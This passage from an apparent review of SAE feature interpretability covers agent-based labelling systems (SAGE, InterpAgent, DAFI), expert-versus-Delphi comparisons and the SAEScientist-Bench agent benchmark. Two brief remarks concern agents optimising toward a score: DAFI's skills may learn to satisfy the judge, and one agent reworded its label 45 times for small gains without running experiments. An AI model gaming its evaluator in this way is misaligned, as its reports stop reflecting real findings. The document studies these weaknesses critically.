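- With 100 directions for the content, the standard deviation is 0.1 and $u = 1$. The bound is $0.798 \times e^{-1/2} \approx 0.48$, so at most 48% of the content's squared size survives.
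- With 900 directions, the standard deviation is 0.033 and $u = 3$. The bound is $0.798 \times e^{-9/2} / 3 \approx 0.003$, or 0.3%.

The exact formula in the proof gives even less, about 15% and 0.04%. A similar result holds for SAEs that keep a fixed number of features. If the code can keep 20 coordinates and the content has 900, the code captures at most about 38% of the content's squared size.

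This loss occurs even with a perfect dictionary, unlike absorption, where a specific feature takes over part of a general one. But the theorem assumes that different pieces of reasoning share only the cue. If all changes of plan also shared a separate direction, a sparse code could keep it as easily as the direction for "wait". Whether such directions exist is an empirical question. Ma and colleagues present the model as motivation for their experiments, and it leaves out how real SAEs learn their directions.

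### How much the result rules out

The definition is deliberately strict, and many useful features would not meet it. For example, the "plant" feature from the ConceptViz search responds to factories but still promotes botanical words. It seems reasonable to hold a label such as "reflection" to a stricter standard, though, because it implies more than "words that often accompany reflection". Ma and colleagues accept that a feature that doesn't meet the definition can still be useful for detecting or steering a behaviour.

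A stronger objection is that comparing maths problems with web text will select many candidate features that have little to do with reasoning, because the two also differ in topic and style. Chen and colleagues used a tighter contrast, with different prompts for the same kind of problem. Ma and colleagues chose their own candidates from the SAE for the DeepSeek-R1 model and do not report results for the 46 features that Galichin and colleagues had selected. Ranking features by their highest activation in a short passage may favour those that respond to single words over those that stay active through a long argument.

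Researchers who call a feature a reasoning feature need to rule out simpler explanations. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) suppressed the three features with the most total activation while a small DeepSeek-R1 model worked on maths problems. This damaged the formatting of formulas and final answers, and suppressing one of the features made the output longer and more repetitive. They conclude that reasoning and formatting are closely linked inside the model. But features chosen for total activation could be ones the model needs for any mathematical text.

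Ma and colleagues also tested features one at a time, and they acknowledge that information about reasoning may be spread over many. *The Culture Within* (2026), a study of cultural reasoning, gives this idea some support. It used SAE features to predict whether a model would respond by resisting or following. The best single feature scored 0.62 in Llama and 0.66 in Gemma, while all active features together scored 0.72 and 0.79. In Qwen, one feature predicted the response with a score of 0.83, but intervening on it changed only about 3% of answers. But a group of cue detectors would also predict better than a single one, so a group needs the same injection and paraphrase tests.

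The problem may also lie partly in training SAEs on single tokens. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. They removed the cue words for backtracking, where a chain of thought abandons one approach and tries another, and tested whether features could still detect it. The best passage-level SAE found 66% of the cases, while two SAEs trained on single tokens found under 5%. This suggests that the model's activations contain information about backtracking beyond the usual cue words, and that whether a feature captures it depends on the SAE. These percentages do not account for false alarms, so to count as backtracking features, the passage-level features would also have to stay inactive on texts such as "Please wait by the entrance".

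## Agents that form and test explanations of a feature

To test supposed reasoning features, Gemini 3 Pro wrote new texts, received the feature's activations on them and revised its hypothesis. The same loop can also produce the initial labels. In the standard method, a language model summarises a fixed set of activating texts. An *agent*, a language model that can use tools over several rounds, can write its own texts and run them through the model under study. Suppose that all the examples for the invented feature 412 are about rain. A model that only summarises them will label the feature "rain", but an agent can also test texts about a garden sprinkler, a bathroom shower and a river, and change the label if one of them activates the feature.

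### Testing several labels at once

SAGE, which Han and colleagues built on GPT-5, starts by drafting four possible labels from ten texts that activate the feature. For each label, it writes a new text that should activate the feature if the label is right. Depending on the result, it accepts the label, rejects it, rewrites it, or keeps it and tries a different text. It can accept several labels for one feature, which suits polysemantic features. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a similar system for neurons, in which agents propose, split and refine explanations.

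For example, the one-shot label for a feature in Qwen3 4B was English contractions with "n't". SAGE tried "won't" and "don't", neither of which activated the feature, and narrowed the label to "can't".

In Gemma 2 2B, new texts based on SAGE's labels activated the feature more reliably than texts based on one-shot labels, with scores 0.20 to 0.50 higher depending on the layer. The gains were much smaller, 0.03 to 0.15, when a simulator used the labels to predict activations on existing texts. The first test resembles the one SAGE uses for feedback. It also contains only texts that should activate the feature, so a label that is too narrow can score very well. If feature 412 were labeled "drizzle", every sentence about drizzle would activate it, and the test would never show that downpours do too.

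*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents InterpAgent, which tests each hypothesis about a feature with 12 prompts that should activate it and 12 similar ones that should not. InterpAgent ranks the hypotheses on seven measures, including detection and fuzzing scores, and uses the measures on which they score worst to decide what to revise. If two hypotheses with different meanings do about equally well, it reports both. One feature's original label was about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, but InterpAgent found that the activating texts were in informal French.

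For each feature, four refined labels were ranked against one original, so a refined label would come first 80% of the time if all five were equally good. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro (79%) and Claude 4 Sonnet (83%) were close to that baseline. With GPT-4o mini, a refined label came first for only 64% of features, so the original came first more often than chance would predict.

The measures are also noisy. Two of the refined labels for the French feature have almost the same wording, yet Cohen's $d$ between positive and negative prompts was 1.39 for one and −0.72 for the other. Twenty-four prompts are probably too few to choose between labels this similar.

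### DAFI's three hypotheses

SAGE and InterpAgent normally rank labels only by what activates the feature. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents DAFI (Dual-End Agentic Feature Interpretation), an agent that also describes the feature's effect on the output and how that effect connects to what activates the feature.

They illustrate this with a feature that is active on "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely" when amplified. The *input hypothesis* is that words for cats activate the feature. The *output hypothesis* is that the feature promotes affectionate words. The *functional hypothesis* connects them: when a text mentions cats, the feature pushes the model towards affectionate language. Labelling the feature either "cats" or "cute things" would leave out half of this connection.

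Each hypothesis has its own score. For the input hypothesis, a language model writes a set $P$ of prompts that fit it and a set $B$ of *boundary prompts*, which are close in meaning but fall outside it. The boundary prompts follow Ma and colleagues' work on close negatives. If $f(x)$ is the feature's activation on prompt $x$ and $\tau$ is a threshold, the Input score is the harmonic mean of two shares:

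$$Act = \frac{|\{x \in P : f(x) > \tau\}|}{|P|}, \qquad Bnd = \frac{|\{x \in B : f(x) \le \tau\}|}{|B|}, \qquad S_{in} = \frac{2 \cdot Act \cdot Bnd}{Act + Bnd}$$

Suppose 9 of 10 prompts about cats activate the feature, and 8 of 10 about dogs and hamsters do not. The score is then $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 / 1.7 \approx 0.85$. The label "pets" would lower $Act$, because prompts about dogs would belong to $P$ but fail to activate the feature. The label "kittens" would lower $Bnd$, because prompts about adult cats would be boundary prompts but would activate the feature. A label that is too broad or too narrow can therefore lower the score.

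For the output hypothesis, DAFI amplifies the feature in texts where it is already active, whereas TokenChange uses random prompts. It records the change $\Delta_v$ in each token's logit and keeps the 30 tokens that rise most, $T^+$, and the 30 that fall most, $T^-$. An LLM judge then sets $a_v$ to 1 for each token that fits the hypothesis and to 0 for the others:

$$S_{out} = \frac{\sum_{v \in T^+} a_v \Delta_v - \sum_{v \in T^-} a_v |\Delta_v|}{\sum_{v \in T^+} \Delta_v}$$

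Suppose amplifying the cat feature raises "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "Tuesday" by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 3. The hypothesis "affectionate words" covers "cute" and "lovely" and scores $5/6 \approx 0.83$. The hypothesis "words that describe animals" also covers "fierce", so it scores $(5 - 3)/6 \approx 0.33$. Liu and colleagues added this penalty for covering lowered tokens because vague hypotheses could score high under the first version of their scoring method by covering every promoted token.

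The Functional score is an LLM judge's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the evidence from both sides supports the proposed connection. A feature passes overall if $Act$ and $Bnd$ are both at least 0.8, the Output score is at least 0.5 and the Functional score is at least 4. If a check fails, DAFI tries to repair only the part that failed. For example, if too many boundary prompts activate the feature, it adds exclusions to the input hypothesis and writes harder boundary prompts. It stops after at most ten rounds and keeps the hypotheses from the best round.

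### Probing without a corpus

DAFI can take its first activating examples from Neuronpedia, but producing those requires running a large corpus through the model. For a single feature, it can instead put each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary into a very short template, such as "The" followed by the token, and check which tokens activate the feature.

Neuronpedia's 45 examples for one feature mostly show the word "the", but the scan turned up "Nel", "Nella" and other forms of "in the", several of them Italian. Another feature was inactive on every token in the simplest template, which contains only a start-of-text marker and the token. When DAFI put "Despite" before the token, 39 tokens activated the feature, including "flawless", "manageable" and "reassurance". Templates this short will probably miss features that depend on a whole paragraph.

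Labels that started from this kind of probing reached an Input score of 88.5%, compared with 91.4% for labels that started from Neuronpedia's examples. For one feature, probing processed 87% fewer tokens than the corpus scan. For 100 features, it processed 86% more, because a single corpus scan covers every feature, while DAFI repeats its follow-up probes for each feature that needs them.

### How well DAFI scores

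Liu and colleagues compared DAFI with SAGE, with TokenChange, and with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. They ran Claude Code on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the same model that DAFI uses, and gave it the same pipeline and pass criteria. The token counts are per feature:

| Method | Features | Input score | Output score | Functional score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 100 | 78.3% | – | – | 0.80 million |
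| TokenChange | 100 | – | 27.8% | – | 0.005 million |
| Claude Code, limited budget | 25 | 84.0% | 35.0% | 2.8 | 3.1 million |
| Claude Code, no limit | 25 | 94.0% | 54.8% | 4.0 | 13.3 million |
| DAFI | 100 | 91.4% | 66.7% | 4.0 | 0.76 million |

The comparisons with SAGE and TokenChange favour DAFI, because DAFI received feedback on these exact scores and kept its best round. The gap between SAGE and DAFI was largest on the boundary prompts, where SAGE scored 72.8% and DAFI scored 91.2%. TokenChange writes its label in one pass and uses less than a hundredth of the tokens. Scoring DAFI's final hypotheses on fresh prompts would show how much of its lead comes from selecting the best round.

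The comparison with Claude Code is fairer because Claude Code could check the same scores after each round. Without a budget limit, it matched DAFI on two of the three scores but used about 17 times as many tokens. The limited version exceeded its budget because it always finished its first round, and only 2 of its 25 features passed. This suggests that DAFI's main advantage over a general agent is that it uses fewer tokens.

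DAFI also stores *skills*, which are notes on successful repairs and general lessons drawn from them. Liu and colleagues tested DAFI on 50 held-out features as it worked through 120 others. The share of held-out features that passed on all scores rose from 58% to 92%, and the average number of rounds fell from 4.0 to 2.4. Skills learned on Gemma also helped a little on Qwen3 1.7B, where the Output score rose from 41.7% to 49.0%. The skills may include better ways to satisfy the judge as well as better ways to investigate a feature.

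To check the Functional score, two people independently rated the functional hypotheses for 40 features without seeing the judge's scores. Their ratings had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the judge's, and their pass decisions matched the judge's in 95% and 92.5% of cases. This is good agreement, but both raters co-wrote the paper, so outside raters would be a stronger check.

### Most features read one thing and write another

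DAFI found input and output hypotheses that both passed for 215 of 250 features, spread over five layers of Gemma 2 2B. Liu and colleagues then sorted these features by how the two sides relate, using a language model's classifications and their own review:

| Relation | Share | Active on | Promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent: the same concept | 29.3% | construction materials | "mortar", "limestone" |
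| Shift: different but connected concepts | 63.7% | tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
| Break: no clear connection | 7.0% | "progress" and related forms | "whilst", "enquiry" |

For 70.7% of the features, the input and output sides differ in meaning. Some of these differences are expected because the model predicts the next word, and the word after "tourism" is rarely "tourism" again. The share also depends on how strictly one defines a shift. For example, one feature is active on legal citations and promotes "statutes" and "enacted". Liu and colleagues count this as a shift, although "legislation" would describe both sides fairly well. The two human raters agreed on the relation for only 70% of the features they rated.

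Vocabulary projection, an output-side method that takes less compute, might have missed much of the difference. Liu and Deng found that in Gemma 2's SAEs, the vector that determines when a feature is active is closely aligned with the vector the feature adds to the model. Gemma's input and output tokens also share their vectors, so a vocabulary projection can just return the words that activate the feature. Liu and colleagues observed this in early layers.

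A one-phrase label hides this difference. Neuronpedia labels one feature "Currency and exchange rates", which fits the texts that activate it. But amplifying the feature promotes words such as "Somalia", "Iraqi" and "Mexican", so steering with it probably wouldn't produce text about money. For most features, it makes sense to write separate labels for the input and the output, and to say which one a claimed link is about.

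The second label also has some practical use. Liu and colleagues had a language model read DAFI's results for 500 AxBench concepts and judge which features would steer well. Averaged over different cut-offs, steering scores were 23% higher with this selection than with no selection. They were 30.5% higher than when features were selected by the output score from *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, so that score did slightly worse than no selection. The output score had worked well in the original study, which used a different model size, judge and method of choosing the steering strength.

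### An agent, Delphi and human experts

Parkhamchuk and Payne got a less encouraging result in *Automating interpretability with agents*, the post in which experts' labels scored below Delphi's. They first checked 50 of Delphi's labels by hand and rejected 19. Seven of these did not capture the right range of activating texts, and another seven described the input when the feature's effect on the output explained it better. Three were unclear or too long, and two were simply wrong.

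They then built an agent to fix these problems. It could sample texts from different levels of activation, write examples meant to break its own hypothesis, see which tokens the feature promotes, steer the model, and score a draft label. On 27 features of Gemma 2 2B, it did no better than Delphi (all figures in per cent):

| Label written by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
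| Human experts | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 67.6 |
| Agent | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 |
| Delphi | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 83.8 |

The post's summary compares the experts' detection score of 58% with the averages for the agent and Delphi. The experts' average is higher than 58%, but still clearly the worst of the three.

The agent's transcripts help explain its result. In one run, it tested four theories, then made 45 attempts to reword its label for a gain of 2%, without running any more experiments. It rarely used steering, because the results could not raise its score. Sometimes it found a good label halfway through but ended with a worse one. The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, compared with less than a cent for InterpAgent with GPT-4o mini.

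### Score, features or explainers?

Parkhamchuk and Payne suspect that the features themselves limit how well labels can score, because splitting, absorption and polysemanticity leave many features without a clean one-sentence description. Features do differ in difficulty. The best labels averaged 91.6% for features with more than half of their activation on a single token, but 76.7% for features with at most a tenth on any one token.

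But the experts' low scores don't show that such a ceiling exists. For one feature, Delphi's label was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's label also included "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. The expert's label covers every text that Delphi's covers, so the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, probably misapplied it. A stronger model might handle careful, qualified labels better.

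In another case, the expert labelled a feature by its effect on the output, as anticipating a next token related to applications. Detection doesn't measure such effects, and the label scored 55%. Delphi's label, which described the texts that activate the feature, scored 85.5%. The expert's label may well be more useful for predicting the model's behaviour.

Parkhamchuk and Payne also wrote a simple script that tried several labelling strategies for each feature and kept the label with the highest score. Its labels scored higher than those from both Delphi and the agent, so neither had reached the best achievable score, although picking the highest of several noisy scores inflates the script's result a little.

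There is some evidence that explainers matter too. In *Multi-shot AutoInterp*, Maher, Schrader and Ayonrinde (2026) gave agents SAE features that are hard to interpret. By revising their explanations after experiments on new texts, the agents predicted activations 7.7% more accurately than existing methods. One feature that had seemed opaque turned out to be active on tokens that represent conceptual parallelism. DAFI's results suggest the same. 8% of its first attempts passed on all scores, and 80% did after refinement, although DAFI used those scores as feedback.

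Agents do not necessarily do better under a different kind of score. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, had an agent explain attention heads and other components instead of SAE features, and measured how well its explanations matched published ones. The agent designed sensible follow-up experiments, but it did only about as well as a model that was shown a fixed set of results once. The published explanations were not always reliable. Researchers had described one head as attending to the previous token, but that token got the most attention in only 42% of 150 new texts. The agent's underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, could also recite the published findings for one task from memory, so a match did not prove that the agent had worked them out.

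In Parkhamchuk and Payne's comparison, the score seems to be the most restrictive limit, since it penalised accurate labels and pushed the agent towards Delphi's style. Running the intruder test on the same 27 features would help separate the other two limits, because it checks whether a feature has a recognisable pattern without using a label.

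## SAEScientist-Bench: can AI agents find the feature for a concept?

SAEScientist-Bench, a benchmark that Tan and colleagues published in September 2026, tests whether an agent can find the feature for a given concept. An agent that explains features starts with the feature instead. A ConceptViz user does the same search by hand, but the agent in this benchmark gets no labels. It has to write its own texts, see which features are active on them, and submit a single feature number.

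### The task

The benchmark has 20 tasks covering 17 concepts. Six concepts are languages, and most of the others are kinds of specialised text, such as tax filings, job postings and weather forecasts. Three concepts appear twice because the tasks use two layers (9 and 20) of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The Gemma Scope SAE for each layer has 131,072 features.

The agent can send up to 64 texts at a time to a tool that runs them through Gemma. The tool either lists the most active features or reports the activations of features the agent names, along with their ranks in the whole dictionary. The agent can't steer Gemma with the tool, so it can't see how a feature affects Gemma's output before submitting that feature.

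For each task, Tan and colleagues chose an *expert feature* as a reference and compiled 20 test texts that the agent never sees. Eight are positives, eight are hard negatives and four are neutral. For Portuguese, the positives are ordinary Portuguese sentences. The hard negatives include a Spanish sentence, an Italian sentence and English sentences about Portuguese grammar. The neutral texts are English sentences about topics such as warranties and orchestras. Ten agents attempted each task three times, for a total of 600 searches.

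### Three scores

A feature's activation on a text is the mean of its three highest token activations, which limits the influence of single words. For example, one Portuguese feature reached 5.56 on a loanword in an English sentence, but at most 2.96 on any token of a Portuguese sentence. Averaging the top three tokens gives 1.85 for the English sentence and 2.60 for the Portuguese one, so the Portuguese sentence scores higher.

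The *Rank* score measures how prominent the feature is on the positive texts. On each one, the most active feature in the dictionary has rank 1, and an inactive feature gets the worst possible rank, 131,072. If $r_f$ is the submitted feature's average rank and $r_{exp}$ the expert feature's, then

$$\text{Rank} = 100 \times \frac{2\,r_{exp}}{r_f + r_{exp}}$$

A feature as prominent as the expert's scores 100, and a more prominent one can score up to 200.

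The *Activation* score measures selectivity, meaning how well the feature separates the eight positives from the twelve other texts:

$$\text{Activation} = 100 \times \max(0,\; 2\,\text{AUROC} - 1)$$

For the *Steering* score, Gemma answers 20 everyday instructions, such as explaining photosynthesis in two sentences, under three conditions. It runs unmodified, with the feature's decoder direction added at every token, and with a random direction of the same length added at the same strength. GPT-4o rates from 0 to 4 how strongly each answer expresses the concept. If $T$ is the average rating in each condition,

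$$\text{Steering} = 100 \times \max\left(0,\; \frac{T_f - \max(T_{base}, T_{random})}{4}\right)$$

The random direction shows whether any push of that size would have introduced the concept. The *Overall* score is the mean of the three scores.

In one Portuguese search, Claude Opus 5 submitted feature 114418. Pairing each of the 8 positive texts with each of the 12 control texts gives 96 pairs. Five positives had higher activations than all 12 controls, for 60 points, and a sixth had a higher activation than six controls, for 6 more. The feature was inactive on the other two positives, and each of these tied with two inactive controls at half a point per tie, for another 2 points. The AUROC is therefore 68/96 ≈ 0.708, and the Activation score is 41.7.

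The expert feature's average rank was 13. The two inactive positives alone raise the average rank of Opus 5's feature to about 32,768, so its Rank score is $100 \times 26 / 32{,}781 \approx 0.08$. None of Gemma's steered answers switched to Portuguese, so its Steering score is 0. The Overall score is (0.08 + 41.7 + 0) / 3 ≈ 13.9.

The Rank score drops sharply when a feature is inactive on even one positive text. In this task, a feature that missed one of the eight could have scored at most 0.16, however prominent it was on the other seven.

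### Results

The table shows each agent's mean scores over all tasks and runs:

| Agent | Rank | Activation | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert features | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 | 85.56 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 | 65.82 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 | 65.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.45 | 92.01 | 29.66 | 65.04 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 | 62.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.25 | 90.90 | 26.55 | 62.57 |
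| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 69.49 | 86.78 | 22.43 | 59.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 | 57.28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.63 | 84.19 | 23.19 | 54.34 |
| GLM-5.2 | 47.66 | 84.85 | 24.28 | 52.27 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 | 50.27 |

The top three agents are less than a point apart, and the standard deviation between runs is about two points for two of them, so their ranking is unreliable. The best agent scores within about six points of the expert features on selectivity. On steering, the best agent reaches only 54% of the expert score.

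A feature can have high selectivity here and still be active on the controls, because AUROC only requires it to be more active on the positives. Kimi K3's features were active on 55% of the hard negatives, and the expert features on 61%.

The averages also combine very inconsistent runs. Depending on the agent, all three runs ended with the same feature on only 20% to 55% of the tasks. Taking the best of three runs on every task would raise Grok 4.6's Steering score from 31.5 to 46.0, still well below the expert features' score.

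Tan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.8 between the Overall score and a general index of model ability. But the correlation is based on only four models, and ranking four models at random would produce one at least that high one time in six.

### Good and bad tests

The agents' searches show which test texts are informative. In the "cat" task, Opus 5 found that feature 19127 activated at 32.9 on a sentence about a pet cat, slightly above the expert feature's 31.0. Opus 5 then tried phrases that contain the letters "cat" but have nothing to do with cats. Feature 19127 reached 44.0 on "Copycat killer" and 24.5 on "Catalytic converter", while the expert feature reached 1.3 and 0. Opus 5 rejected 19127 and submitted the expert feature.

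Feature 19127 is probably active on many kinds of text, although Tan and colleagues conclude that it detects the letters "cat". In another search in their appendix, Kimi K3 was looking for a Portuguese feature in the same layer and measured 19127's activation at 35.3 on an English text about buying vegetables and 39.8 on its Spanish translation. Neither text contains "cat". Opus 5 was right to reject the feature, but testing it on a neutral sentence would have been enough to rule it out and would have suggested a better explanation.

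GPT-5.6 Sol's search for a Portuguese feature shows why it helps to vary the positive texts. Feature 68458 had an activation of 33.8 on a passage about a Sunday morning but was inactive on a request to book a restaurant table, so Sol dropped it. Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna submitted the feature in the runs that Tan and colleagues compare, and it scored zero on Steering.

Sol had to search further to find its own choice, feature 49607. The feature was not among the 80 most active on any of Sol's first eight Portuguese passages. When Sol asked for the top 500 on a larger set of texts, the feature appeared on nine of twelve lists.

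Good controls don't help an agent that misreads them. Opus 5 tested the same passage in three languages before submitting feature 114418 for Portuguese. The feature's activation was 3.8 in Portuguese, 1.2 in Spanish and 4.5 in English, and the English result should have ruled it out.

GLM-5.2 made a similar mistake when it looked for a feature for clinical symptom reports. It sensibly rejected one candidate that was active on all kinds of medical text, another that was active on a headache but not a sore throat, and a third that was more active on a customer complaint than on real symptoms. But the feature it submitted was also active, at 70.3, on a symptom-free patient history of a married accountant with no known allergies. GLM-5.2 dismissed this as negligible in its report. With the feature turned up, Gemma responded to a request to introduce itself with "I am a 32-year-old male presenting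 with a history of hypertension". The feature seems to represent the format of a patient record at least as much as the symptoms.

Writing more texts per search did not reliably lead to better results. Kimi K3 wrote an average of 39 and had the best Overall score, while Sol wrote an average of 115 and came seventh. Opus 5 rarely failed to find the expert feature, which turned up in 57 of its 60 searches, but it submitted that feature in only 25. In 27 searches, it tested the expert feature directly and then chose a different one. Sonnet 5 submitted the expert feature in 24 searches, but in another 21 the feature appeared on a list and Sonnet 5 never tested it.

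### How a perfectly selective feature can rank low

The appendix lists which feature each agent submitted in one Portuguese run. The approximate values in this table follow from the published activations:

| Feature | Submitted by | Rank | Activation | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41424 (expert) | Kimi K3 | 100 | 100 | 85.0 |
| 49607 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.0 | 100 | 88.8 |
| 27283 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.8 | 91.7 | 84.4 |
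| 68458 | Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6, Luna | below 0.2 | about 46 | 0 |
| 114418 | Opus 5, GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2 | 0.08 | 41.7 | 0 |
| 84579 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | below 0.1 | about 40 | 0 |

Only Kimi K3 discovered the expert feature. Sol and Opus 4.8 found different features that steer about as well, though one sentence in the paper can be read as saying that all three discovered the expert feature.

Sol's feature separates the test texts perfectly. It is active on all eight positives and on only one control, where its activation is lower than on any positive. But its activations on the positives are only 2.6 to 10.0, compared with 14.4 to 25.4 for the expert feature. Many other features, such as ones for a sentence's topic or grammar, can be more active than that on a Portuguese sentence. Sol's feature has an average rank of 643, which is still in the top 0.5% of the dictionary, but the expert feature's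 average rank is 13. The Rank score is therefore $100 \times 26 / 656 \approx 4$.

Whether this low score is fair depends on what the link is for. A weakly active feature contributes little to the SAE's reconstruction, so Sol's feature is probably not the dictionary's main way of representing Portuguese. But Sol's feature is at least as good as the expert's for detecting Portuguese or making Gemma write it, even though its Overall score is 64.2 and the expert's is 95.0. The choice of scores also affects the agents' ranking. Averaging only Activation and Steering would put Sol within 1.5 points of first place.

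There is some evidence that Sol's feature matches the concept better. In Sol's tests, the expert feature activated more strongly on an English description of the Portuguese language (33.7) than on two Portuguese passages (21.0 and 26.8), while Sol's feature stayed at zero on the description. In Opus 4.8's tests, the expert feature reached 45.6 on a French text about Brazil and 10.0 on a Portuguese text. It doesn't respond to every related topic, since it was inactive on Kimi K3's English text about tourism in Portugal. But its activations on the English description and the French text cast doubt on the label "Portuguese text", and would have given an agent good reason to reject the feature.

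The hidden texts did not reveal this problem because their hard negatives are single short sentences. Even among these, the expert feature reached 13.0 on an English sentence about two Portuguese words, just below its lowest activation on a positive. The hidden texts also contain no Galician, the closest relative of Portuguese, and both features were somewhat active on Galician in Sol's tests.

### The gap between selectivity and steering

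The three Portuguese features that separate the texts well also steer well, and the three that fail to steer separate the texts poorly. These results don't support Tan and colleagues' conclusion that several agents found features with near-perfect separation but that very few of these features steer reliably. The averages over all 20 tasks do show a gap between separation and steering, so it must come mostly from other concepts.

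An obvious reason for the gap is that the agents could measure activations but not steering. Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.31 between interpretability and steering for SAEs trained on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, one of the benchmark's two layers.

The choice of layers may matter too. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* reports that features in the first half of the Gemma 2 models tend to reflect the tokens that activate them and barely promote those tokens in the output. Features that strongly promote their own top tokens become common only in the last third. Layer 9 is in the first quarter of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers, and layer 20 is near the middle.

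That paper's example of a selective feature that steers badly is a layer 8 feature that is active on the word "primary". Turning it up moderately had no clear effect, and turning it up further made the model keep repeating "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Still, the Portuguese features show that an early layer can contain features that steer well, at least towards a language.

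The most direct remedy would be to let agents steer before they submit a feature. Screening the candidates by output score would take less compute, since it needs only one run of the model per feature. In layer 20 of the same chat model, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average AxBench steering score from 0.293 to 0.546. Screening may not always help, since it did slightly worse than no selection in the DAFI study.

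The features that Jørgensen and Hansen matched to forum tags steered well even without that screen, but they had to be active on a sizeable share of a post's tokens. In SAEScientist-Bench, three tokens are enough for a high activation. Agents might do better by looking for features that stay active throughout a text.

Submitting a single feature could also be a handicap if the SAE has split the concept into several. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* tested a method that chooses features by their activations, then adds others with similar directions, giving less weight to the less similar ones. Adding these features improved average steering success in all 24 comparisons, but by at most 4.5 percentage points. Those experiments already steered with many features, so they don't measure how much an agent loses by submitting only one.

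### How good is the expert baseline?

The expert features have an advantage on the Activation score. Tan and colleagues took some of them, such as the one for "cat", directly from public steering presets on Neuronpedia. For the rest, they searched with six positive and six negative texts, then checked the candidates on the same 20 texts that later served as the hidden test. Because those texts helped to select the features, the expert score of 98.92 is less impressive than it looks, and the gap between it and the agents' scores of around 92 on unseen texts may be smaller than it appears in the table.

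Presets could also favour the experts on steering, since people presumably publish a preset because it works. This doesn't explain the gap for "cat", where every agent got the same Steering score, probably because they all submitted the expert feature.

The steering strengths make the comparison harder to interpret. Each expert feature had a fixed strength. For an agent's feature, the evaluation tested five strengths between 0.5 and 1.5 times the expert's and discarded any that produced an incoherent answer to any of five practice prompts. If none passed, it tested much weaker ones. It then used the strength that produced the most keywords for the concept. This tuning should help the agents, but the coherence check could force their features to a lower strength than the expert's, which did not have to pass the check.

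The Steering score does not measure whether an answer is coherent or follows the instruction. On 13 tasks where every agent submitted a different feature from the expert's at least once, 21% to 32% of the answers steered with those alternatives were degenerate, meaning incoherent, badly repetitive or cut off. Tan and colleagues give no comparable figure for the expert features.

For real estate listings, the features that agents chose actually steered much better than the expert's:

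| Feature | AUROC | Steering | Follows the instruction (0–4) | Degenerate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27182 (expert) | 1.000 | 39.4 | 0.5 | – |
| 17219 | 0.917 | 90.0 | 1.1 | 32.5% |
| 84434 | 1.000 | 94.4 | 1.1 | 52.5% |

In nine searches, Sol, Grok 4.6 and Kimi K3 submitted feature 17219 seven times and never submitted the expert feature. Sol and Grok 4.6 had rejected feature 84434 because it was active on advertisements for things other than housing. The hidden controls didn't expose this fault, so 84434 scored higher than 17219. An agent can therefore lose points by testing more strictly than the benchmark does.

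GPT-4o's ratings are another weak point. It received the three answers in random order, without being told which was which, and rated them twice, but some ratings are hard to defend. For a question about HTTP requests, the expert feature and Sol's feature both produced answers in Portuguese, and GPT-4o gave them 4 and 2.5 for expressing the concept. For an instruction to write a four-line poem about moonlight, it gave a four-line English poem about moonlight 0 for following the instruction, and gave a repetitive eleven-line Portuguese poem 4. GPT-4o seems to have mixed up the two scales. Tan and colleagues list the automatic judge among the benchmark's limitations and report no comparison with human ratings.

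## Models trained to put features into words

Agents such as DAFI test many texts to describe a single feature. A much shorter method is to put the feature's direction into a language model, which writes the label without any activating texts. A model that turns vectors into descriptions is called a *verbaliser*. A vocabulary projection also needs no texts, but it produces a list of tokens that a person or another model still has to interpret.

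In the simplest version, researchers write a prompt that asks for the meaning of a placeholder word, then replace the placeholder's embedding with the feature's vector. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is fragile without training. A small change in the vector's length can produce a fluent description unrelated to the vector. Recent work therefore trains the verbaliser, and the methods differ mainly in what they train it on.

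### Natural Language Autoencoders

Anthropic's method needs no labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. The verbaliser receives an activation vector $h$ from one layer of the target model and writes a text $t$ of up to about 500 tokens. The *reconstructor* sees only the text and computes an estimate of the vector, $\hat{h}(t)$. As in an SAE, the aim is to rebuild the activation, but the code in the middle is English. The team measures success by the fraction of variance explained:

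$$FVE = 1 - \frac{E\,\|h - \hat{h}(t)\|^2}{E\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives a mean squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructor gets 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

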